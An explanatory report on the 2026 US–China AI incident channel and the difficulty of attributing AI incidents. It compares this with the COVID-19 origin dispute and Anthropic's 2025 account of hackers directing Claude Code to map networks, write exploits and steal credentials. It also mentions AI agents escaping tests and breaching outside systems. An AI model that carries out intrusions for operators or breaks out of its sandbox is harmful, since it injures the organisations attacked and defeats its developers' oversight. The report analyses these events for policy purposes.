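# Whether a Disputed AI Incident Could End US–China Talks on AI Safety

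## The US–China AI incident channel and what can be disputed about an incident

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, through which each government could warn the other of a serious incident involving artificial intelligence (AI). For example, an AI program might shut down a hospital or escape the control of the company running it. The two governments also created a recurring meeting on the risks and benefits of AI. Diplomats call such talks between governments an official dialogue, or Track I.

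Neither arrangement will help much unless the US and China can discuss an incident that may be one side's fault, and they have handled such discussions poorly before. They never agreed on the origin of COVID-19, and an international study of it broke down in bitter disagreement. A dispute over who caused an AI incident might end the AI talks too.

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that take a series of actions, such as running commands, towards a goal) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents ran on models from the US company OpenAI. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the US broadcaster VOA. China was not the victim in either case. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if it had been, it is unclear how Washington could have convinced Beijing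 that no deliberate attack was under way.

### From Geneva to Washington, 2024–2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. American officials complained of Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained of American technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office. When Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden also raised Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, but both leaders still stressed the importance of keeping a strategic channel of communication.

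Official talks on AI then lapsed until President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the subsequent announcement by Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration.

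Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials wanted the talks because they thought these would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible motive, but it also gives China a reason to reveal little. The same problem arises whenever an incident exposes how a country's best systems work.

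The September exchange took place within consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news group UDN, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the chairs, and adds that preparations for the next round have also been made through the trade mechanism. The same people are therefore responsible for the AI talks and for tariffs. This may protect the AI talks, since both governments want the trade talks to continue, but a quarrel over tariffs could just as easily spread to the AI talks.

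### What the two governments agreed, in two versions

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published its account, which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the account, the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and had agreed to a bilateral communication channel "for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while AI researchers usually use it to mean a system smarter than any human.

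China's version appeared the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Item seven of the eight is a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel "for AI incidents". The substance matches. The differences are these:

- The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's list has no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.
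- "By November" would allow an earlier meeting, while "in November" would not.

Neither difference matters much to how a hotline works, but it is a little discouraging that the two governments could not publish a single text about a channel meant to prevent misunderstanding.

Both versions leave out far more important details. Berkowitz (2026) noted immediately in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would sit at each end of the channel. Nearly two months after the agreement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due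 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for the channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that both governments would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them before they could warn each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

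Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, discussed the same gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wants the two sides to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also cites a Chinese source close to the negotiations, who said that time was very short in September and that specifics would have to wait for November.

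### Shenzhen, and what came after

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They met despite new American restrictions on chips, which Beijing had protested, and a spying scandal around the head of the US chip company Nvidia.

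The results on AI are hard to pin down, because the two sides described different things:

- Trump told reporters in Washington on 20 November that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) observed.
- Bessent said on the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
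- Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi had called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. Its account contains neither the guardrails nor the military understanding.

VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding, and Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. If such a drone killed someone, Beijing and Washington could both claim they had kept the agreement as they remembered it.

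Trump's guardrails also seem to conflict with his other remarks that week. At the APEC summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders as taking opposing positions. Trump's own statements are compatible if he distinguishes an arrangement between two countries from a global rule, but he has not said that he does.

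Later reports suggest that the formal November round was separate from the Shenzhen summit, which The Korea Times had taken to be the "next exchange". UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece that the Chinese business publication Caixin ran five days after the summit, also described the next dialogue as set for November. It is unclear whether the delegations met on the 27th, or with what result. None of the coverage cited above names an office that staffs the incident channel or describes a message sent over it. For now, it is sensible to assume that the channel has been agreed but may not yet be operating.

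The next fixed date is the Group of Twenty (G20) summit of large economies in Miami in December. Both leaders have confirmed they will meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Neither CNA nor The Straits Times gives an AI agenda for that meeting.

Scholars, former officials and company staff from the two countries also meet in unofficial, or Track II, dialogues, where they cannot bind their governments. The best known on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, and a series that Brookings and Beijing's Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Some meetings also include current officials, and Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) describes one from August 2026 with AI on its agenda.

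### Four questions about who caused an incident

A judgement about who caused an incident is an attribution. People speak of attribution as though it were one finding, "China did it" or "the Americans did it". For an AI incident it is better to ask four questions:

1. Who made the tool?
2. Which AI model ran it?
3. Who operated it?
4. Did a state direct the operator?

Suppose the cranes at a Chinese container port stop for two days. Investigators trace the stoppage to hacking software that a criminal group in Eastern Europe wrote and sells online. An AI agent used the software. The agent ran on an American company's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the company's supervision. Four freelancers in Brazil, hired by a Middle Eastern intelligence service, started the agent.

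If a Chinese spokesman announced that American AI had shut the port, he would be right about the model, but listeners would probably think he meant the American government, which had nothing to do with it. An American spokesman could reply that the United States was not involved, meaning the government, and sound like a liar to anyone who had seen the evidence about the model. They could go on like this for months without either saying anything false.

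The evidence for each answer also comes from a different source. The code may reveal who wrote the tool, although criminals buy, steal and imitate code. If a company hosted the model on its own servers, its records could show which account used it, but a downloaded model may leave no such records. Payments and login times may help identify the operators. Whether a state gave the orders is the most contentious question, and the evidence for it is often the hardest to share because it usually comes from spying. The government that holds it is reluctant to show it to anyone, least of all the government it accuses.

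Accidents also complicate the scheme. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. If an agent leaves a test and breaks into an outside system, the company that ran the test is the operator, but it did not order the break-in. No state directed the operator in that case, though the victim may find that very hard to believe. An outsider looking at the victim's logs would see an intrusion whether or not a state had ordered it.

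### How sure is sure?

Investigators rarely know an answer outright, so they attach a degree of certainty to it. US intelligence agencies keep two things apart. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true; under the agencies' standard for written analysis, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind the judgement, and comes in three levels:

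- High confidence generally means good information from several sources. The judgement can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough corroboration for the higher level.
- Low confidence means fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or doubtful sources.

In the port example, analysts might have high confidence about the tool, moderate confidence about the model and the operators, and low confidence about the intelligence service. A single headline figure hides these differences and the way uncertainty compounds. If analysts put the chance of being right at 80 per cent on the tool, and at 80 per cent on each later answer provided the earlier ones are right, the chance that the whole account is right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The account is then more likely than not to contain a mistake.

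None of this vocabulary binds China. The published terms of the September agreement contain no common scale for confidence, so Chinese officials could read a phrase such as "moderate confidence" as a careful statement of doubt or as an accusation without proof. Public statements make this worse because officials tend to name the culprit without giving the confidence level.

### What a dispute could do to the channel

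After a disputed incident the channel could end up in one of three conditions.

The incident channel could be under suspension, meaning that one government has announced a halt, usually as a protest. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The AI dialogue and the incident channel are separate arrangements, so a government could suspend one and keep the other open.

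US and Chinese officials could meet through the incident channel without sharing useful information. They might exchange prepared positions and report a candid discussion, while each side withholds whatever could help the other assign blame. The military hotline between the two countries hints at this risk, since contacts over it remained limited after both governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A company that has just lost control of its best model has a strong reason to keep the details from a foreign government, and its own government may well agree.

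The channel could also keep working, even if the two governments disagree about the culprit and criticize each other in public. For that, a warning must arrive while the recipient can still act on it and must include something the recipient can use, such as the addresses the intruding agent is operating from. The port's engineers need those addresses on the first day, but they can wait much longer to learn who hired the Brazilians.

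Suspension is the easiest of these conditions to observe, because a government that suspends talks in protest wants people to notice. Outsiders can't easily tell an empty channel from a working one, since both produce meetings, photographs and short statements. The difference may become clear only when a warning about the next incident comes late.

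## The COVID-19 origin dispute and the failed joint study

Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan noticed the disease in December 2019, and most of the argument since then has been over whether people caught the virus, SARS-CoV-2, from an animal or it escaped during research. An international team went to Wuhan to investigate in early 2021. By July the Chinese government had rejected the plan for the next phase, and the joint study never resumed.

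The evidence had gaps from the start, but at each stage people also chose who would collect it, who could see it, and how much to claim before seeing it.

### Accusations first, then terms

Officials in each country suggested the other was to blame before any inquiry existed. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, wrote on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. On 30 April Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses. Neither man offered evidence that outsiders could check.

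In May the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to identify the animal the virus came from (its "zoonotic source") and how it reached people. The request was sensible because earlier coronavirus outbreaks had started with animals, but it gave investigators no clear mandate to examine a laboratory.

WHO cannot send inspectors into a country that does not want them, so its staff had to negotiate. An advance team visited China in July. According to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), the Chinese hosts also arranged a video call with Shi Zhengli's coronavirus team at the Wuhan institute, at WHO's request. The two sides settled their terms by 31 July. Under these terms, which WHO (2020) published in November:

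- Phase 1 would consist of short studies in Wuhan, such as reviews of old hospital records, interviews with early patients, and a map of the stalls and supply chains at the Huanan market, which many early patients had visited.
- Phase 2 would follow up whatever Phase 1 found, in China or anywhere else.
- China and WHO both had to agree on the members of the team.
- The investigators would not exclude any hypothesis, but their list of studies contained no audit of a laboratory. The closest item was a suggestion to test stored blood from groups at higher risk, including laboratory workers.

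The United States, the government most likely to push for tougher terms, had little say in them. The Trump administration had given formal notice in early July that the country would leave WHO. *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins* (Nebehay, 2020) reports that in November the US health official Garrett Grigsby complained that WHO had not negotiated the terms transparently and that they departed from the mandate. His complaint was reasonable, although tougher terms might have meant no visit at all.

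WHO chose ten experts from ten countries and sent the list to Beijing on 30 September. Two weeks later, the Chinese government replied that it had no objection. Seven people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined the ten, and China supplied an equal number of members, 17. Peter Ben Embarek, a food safety specialist at WHO, and Liang Wannian, a Chinese professor, led the team together. According to the joint report (WHO, 2021), every member formally served as an individual scientist with an equal voice, but the Chinese members had to go on working under the government whose conduct was in question.

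The expert from the United States was Peter Daszak, whose organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan institute. WHO reviewed the members' declared interests and decided that none compromised the work, but critics who suspected a laboratory accident would not accept him as neutral.

The study was nominally joint fact-finding, in which both sides of a dispute supply investigators and evidence. Both sides supplied investigators, but almost all the evidence came from one side.

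### Fourteen days in Wuhan

The visit lasted from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The international members spent the first two weeks in quarantine, talking to their Chinese colleagues by video. That left 14 days of work in person, the epidemiologist Thea Fischer said in WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19* (2021). Because of health rules, the hosts and visitors had to agree on every site visit in advance. The visitors spent part of one afternoon at an exhibition about COVID-19 and went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February.

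Chinese researchers had already done most of the analysis. They had searched 76,253 records of patients with respiratory illness in October and November 2019 for possible COVID-19 cases from before the known outbreak. Clinicians picked out 92, about one in 830, and ruled them all out after further tests and review. They may well have been right. But if the initial filter was too strict, it would have excluded the mild early cases that mattered most, and a visitor who saw only the 92 could not have known. Checking would require applying a looser filter to the full set of records.

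Dominic Dwyer, the Australian member of the visiting team, said after the trip that the team had asked for raw patient data on the 174 known cases from December 2019 and had received a summary. At the briefing, Ben Embarek acknowledged such difficulties. He cited privacy laws, which exist in most countries, and the work of compiling records from hundreds of clinics, and he expected the team to get the missing data in Phase 2. These explanations were reasonable, but the delay meant that the team would present its conclusions before it saw the data, if it saw them at all.

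The visit did produce useful evidence. Of 923 samples that Chinese scientists had taken from surfaces, drains and other parts of the Huanan market, 73 contained traces of the virus. More than 80,000 samples from animals across China contained none. The team also traced the market's wildlife sellers back to farms in provinces where bats carry related viruses, which gave Phase 2 a starting point.

### "Extremely unlikely"

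WHO published the joint report on 30 March. The team had rated four possible routes on a five-step scale, which its members themselves described as arbitrary:

| Route into humans | Rating |
|---|---|
| Through an intermediate animal | likely to very likely |
| Directly from the original host animal | possible to likely |
| Through frozen food | possible |
| Through a laboratory incident | extremely unlikely |

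The team gave arguments for and against a laboratory origin. The Wuhan institute had sequenced RaTG13, the closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2, and a different Wuhan laboratory had moved to a site near the market on 2 December 2019. But RaTG13 differs from SARS-CoV-2 at nearly 1,200 positions in its genome, too many for it to be the direct ancestor. The laboratories had no record of a closer virus and reported no suspicious illnesses and no SARS-CoV-2 antibodies among their staff.

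Most of that reassurance came from the laboratories themselves. Ben Embarek told reporters that the team had not fully investigated or audited any laboratory. It had relied on hours of conversation with staff and managers, and had given the laboratory hypothesis less attention because it was not the study's main focus. The team could fairly say that it found no evidence of an accident, but "extremely unlikely" is a much stronger claim.

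The joint study's treatment of frozen food makes its rating of the laboratory hypothesis look worse. The team found no conclusive evidence that food transmits the virus and judged it very improbable that a host animal had contaminated frozen goods. It still called the route possible and proposed follow-up studies. For laboratories, it proposed only routine internal reviews worldwide and attention to any new evidence. The frozen-food hypothesis was more comfortable for China because it allowed for the virus having come from abroad.

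The team also negotiated its ratings, since it decided everything by consensus. Ben Embarek defended this process, saying that members could have recorded a disagreement in the report. But in a Danish television documentary in August 2021, he said his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. He later complained that English-language media had mistranslated the interview.

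Tedros distanced himself from the verdict on the day it came out. "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough," he said (Axios, *WHO chief*, 2021). He also said that the team had struggled to get raw data (McGregor, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*, 2021). Fourteen governments, including that of the United States, published a joint statement of concern. An anonymous member of the international team then told China Daily that they were surprised and dissatisfied by Tedros's remarks, and warned that WHO would be responsible if the next phase reached a deadlock.

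### The refusal, and four more years without the data

In May 2021 President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. After that, anything China gave to WHO could also be used in an intelligence inquiry by its main rival. On 15 July Tedros said that a lack of raw data on the first days of the outbreak was holding up the investigation, according to Interaksyon's *China should provide raw data on pandemic's origins* (2021), a reprint of a Reuters report. The next day he proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

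China rejected the plan on 22 July. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of its National Health Commission, said it defied common sense and science, and Chinese officials argued that the search should move to other countries. Because China rejected the whole plan, the dispute over laboratories also held up the much less controversial work on farms and market suppliers.

WHO then set up a group of 27 independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). The group could evaluate evidence and recommend studies, but it could not obtain anything that a government withheld. In March 2023 foreign scientists found genetic data from the Huanan market swabs, which Chinese researchers had uploaded to an international database. Some swabs that contained the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, a species that can catch it. The data disappeared from public view soon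 after the foreign scientists contacted the Chinese researchers. Tedros said that China should have shared the data three years earlier. The data could not prove that the animals were infected, but they were among the most useful evidence about the market, and the joint team had not seen them in 2021.

SAGO published its main report in June 2025. Much of the information that it needed to evaluate every hypothesis was still missing, as WHO (2025) announced. The organisation had asked China for three things:

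- hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from early patients
- more detail on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets
- information on research and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories

Tedros said China had provided none of it. The experts also disagreed among themselves. One resigned, and three asked WHO to remove their names from the report, according to Global News.

### Where the positions stand

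Supporters of natural spillover, meaning infection from an animal, point to earlier outbreaks that began in animals, the clustering of early patients around the Huanan market, and the raccoon dog DNA found there. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that the outbreak began in a city with a leading centre for coronavirus research, and that China has withheld the centre's records. Supporters of this view have not shown that any laboratory had SARS-CoV-2 or a close ancestor of it before the outbreak.

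SAGO's position lies between these. In a *Nature* article excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of its original members wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can be certain without more data. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident.

US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The best public guide to their disagreement is a January 2025 memo that the government released after a lawsuit. Hart quotes it at length in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, which argues for a laboratory leak.

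| Agency | More likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | research-related incident | moderate |
| Department of Energy | research-related incident | low |
| CIA | research-related incident | low |
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | contact with an infected animal | low in 2021; current levels unclear |

The CIA had been undecided until then. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked From* (2025) reports that, according to a source who spoke to NBC News, the agency's analysts changed their minds after reviewing old information, without new intelligence. The term "research-related incident" can also cover more than a laboratory leak. In 2021, the agencies' version of the hypothesis included a researcher catching the virus while collecting samples from animals.

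China could not check this reasoning. A covering letter from ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, lists seven other agencies that withheld parts of this memo and an earlier one. Hart counts nine fully redacted pages. When Washington accuses Beijing of hiding evidence, Beijing can fairly answer that it has never seen the evidence behind the accusation.

China's position hardened in 2025. On 30 April, 12 days after the White House launched a web page promoting the laboratory explanation, Beijing published a white paper on the pandemic. The white paper called for a thorough investigation in the United States, according to *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing* (2025) from China's National Health Commission. It also told the United States to stop pretending to be "deaf and dumb", The Jerusalem Post reported. No independent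 body has found good evidence for an American origin.

### How the dispute damaged cooperation

The early accusations made it riskier for China to be candid. Once Trump had blamed the Wuhan institute, any document Chinese officials handed over might become evidence against them. This was a practical worry as well as a matter of pride. Missouri sued China in April 2020, and a US judge awarded the state about 24 billion dollars in 2025. But the accusations cannot explain all of the secrecy. On 3 January 2020, before any American politician had blamed anyone, the Chinese health authorities ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy samples of the new virus and not to publish findings without permission.

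China's role in setting the terms gave the team access but made its report less credible. Critics of the verdict could attack how the team had reached it without engaging with the evidence. The parts of the report that deserved to be taken seriously, such as the work on market samples and supply chains, were doubted along with its rating of the laboratory hypothesis.

The team's haste left Tedros with two bad options. He could accept "extremely unlikely", a judgement he thought premature, or he could ask for audits, which would let Chinese officials say he was reopening a question that WHO's own experts had settled. If the team had written "not yet investigated", a request for audits would have been the obvious next step, and although China might still have refused, it would have had a weaker excuse.

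By this time politicians in Washington and Beijing had committed themselves to answers, which made it very hard for anyone in either capital to say they didn't know. Officials who have publicly denied responsibility have strong reasons to dispute later findings, and those who have publicly accused someone rarely want to admit doubt. In June 2026, although the agencies were still divided, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard treated a laboratory origin as a fact in ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*.

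The dispute directly damaged scientific cooperation. On 24 April 2020 the US National Institutes of Health cancelled a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed part of the money to the Wuhan institute to study bat coronaviruses. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. These decisions ended one of the main American-funded programmes studying these viruses in China and cut American scientists off from the laboratory they most wanted to know about.

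The origin dispute cannot account for the whole decline, because other strains began before the pandemic. The two countries had been fighting over tariffs since 2018. That year the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, and many researchers became wary of working with Chinese colleagues. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 since 2017. Some joint work would probably have ended even without the dispute, though nobody can say how much.

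### What an AI incident would share with the outbreak

An AI incident could easily begin the same way. If an agent running in a Shanghai laboratory broke into American hospital computer systems, the laboratory would hold the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, and the Chinese government would control access to both. Reporters would ask the White House within hours who was responsible, and a president who blamed China that afternoon would find it awkward to say a month later that a Chinese start-up had caused the break-in by accident.

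However, logs, which automatically record what a computer system did, are easier to share than the physical traces of an outbreak. Most of those traces decay or get used up. The authorities closed the Huanan market for disinfection on 1 January 2020, and later investigators could not test animals that traders had already sold. A log can be copied exactly in seconds, so its owner can hand over a copy and keep the original. The owner can also publish a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, so that others can detect any later changes. Someone could still edit the log before computing the fingerprint, and companies routinely delete old logs. Even so, two teams in two countries could examine the same log at the same time, which was never possible with a swab stored in Wuhan.

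The victim of an AI incident also has evidence of its own, whereas nearly all the useful evidence about the COVID-19 outbreak was in China. In the example of the stopped port cranes, the port would hold records of the intrusion and the American developer would know how its model behaves. Each side would have evidence the other needed, and so a reason to trade, provided that neither had already announced a conclusion.

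Much of this evidence would belong to companies. A cloud provider or an AI developer could send technical details to a foreign victim on the first day, before any diplomat had approved a statement. It might also say nothing, on the advice of its lawyers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. If American investigators asked the Shanghai laboratory for its logs, they could still have to wait for the Chinese government.

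## Anthropic's 2025 espionage report and China's accusations against the NSA

In September 2025, hackers used the AI model Claude to attack organisations around the world. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, held the best evidence of the attacks in its own logs and did not have to ask a foreign government for it. On 13 November it publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Beijing dismissed the accusation the next day.

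Chinese agencies made similar accusations that year against the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. In April they accused it of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games in Harbin, and in October of cyberattacks on the centre that keeps China's official time. A Chinese investigator said the Harbin attackers had also used AI.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group the company labels GTG-1002. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of break-ins. In the ten days after it detected the campaign in mid-September, the company banned the hackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted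 the authorities.

The operators chose the targets and built software that passed tasks to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. Most of the hacking tools it ran were free programs that legitimate security testers also use. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it, and decided what to take.

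Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It did not publish the calculation, and the share depends heavily on what one counts. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving, which puts the human share of the time at roughly 1 to 14 per cent. But people made the most important decisions, which Anthropic estimated at perhaps four to six per campaign.

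Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the campaign as less autonomous than the company's report did. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that people did the hardest part, which was building the framework. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, so the gain was that one operator could do far more.

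Claude also made mistakes, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic first claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

### Who could check the answers

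Anthropic's answers to the four attribution questions are of very uneven quality:

1. *Who made the tool?* The hackers built the framework, mostly around open-source programs. Anthropic could see only how the framework used Claude, and the company acknowledged that it had no view of anything else.
2. *Which AI model ran it?* Claude did. Anthropic's own records show this directly.
3. *Who operated it?* Anthropic knew the accounts and when they were active. It named no people.
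4. *Did a state direct the operator?* Anthropic answered yes, and said China.

Anthropic can be about as certain of the second answer as attribution allows, but investigators without the model owner's records often cannot tell which model was used. Infosecurity Magazine describes a later campaign against organisations in Taiwan in which researchers watched AI agents divide up the work and change plans but could not determine which model was running them.

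The fourth answer is much harder to judge. The full report calls GTG-1002 Chinese state-sponsored without giving a confidence level, while the shorter announcement says "high confidence". Anthropic did not define the phrase and, as a private company, does not have to follow the definitions US intelligence agencies use, so readers cannot tell how many sources the company had or how good they were.

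Anthropic staff later explained some of the reasoning. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted to spy on these targets. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of AI, gave Congress similar reasons in December and added that the hackers took their lunch breaks on Chinese time. His testimony appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

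The working hours are weaker evidence than they sound, because Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share China's time zone. The holiday does point to China, but a criminal gang or a private security firm there would take the same day off. People in China can also do sophisticated hacking without orders from Beijing. Anthropic later reported on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to hunt for software flaws, and identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

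The overlap with earlier state hacking would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders could not examine it. Klein said he could not divulge everything that pointed to China. The published evidence makes it likely that the operators were in China, but the claim that the state sponsored them rests mainly on evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd because Chinese state hackers could have used a private model, and a big American company was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that they used Claude because American models were the best available. Both explanations assume a state was behind the campaign, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

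### Doubts among security researchers

The report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others check for the same intruder, though many security researchers wanted them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that an organisation that suspects GTG-1002 attacked it therefore has nothing to compare with its own records. He contrasted this with a recent advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners, which gave detailed indicators of Chinese state-sponsored espionage.

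The British researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were off-the-shelf and existing defences could already detect them. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes one researcher calling the report "marketing guff", and adds that Anthropic did not answer its request for technical information. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to intervene.

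Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. This reasonably answers the complaint that Anthropic did not help defenders, but only for those that received the indicators. It does not help a small company in Malaysia find out whether it was a target, or help anyone assess the accusation against China. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution at that point, but added that this did not make the attribution wrong.

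The critics gave good reasons to doubt how useful and novel the findings were, but little reason to think the campaign never happened. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations, any of which could have contradicted it, so inventing 30 targets would have been a large risk.

### Beijing's denial and Congress's belief

On 14 November Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking (The Star, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, 2025). Chinese spokesmen say much the same about nearly every hacking accusation, including well-documented ones. His objection about evidence had some merit here, because the report did not explain how Anthropic had identified the group.

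Congress was much more willing to believe Anthropic's account. On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic, Google and a quantum security company to testify at a hearing on 17 December. On 2 December two senators, one from each party, wrote to the National Cyber Director, the White House official who coordinates cyber policy. Their letter, Hassan and Ernst (2025), relies entirely on Anthropic's account of the attack. They asked when the company had told the government about the attack and which agencies were investigating. Those are sensible questions, but one would normally want the answers before treating the attribution as settled.

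The claims also became stronger as people repeated them. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that hackers had used Claude to "breach" at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had counted 30 targets and a handful of breaches. In his testimony, Graham said the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group, which the November report had described only as state-sponsored.

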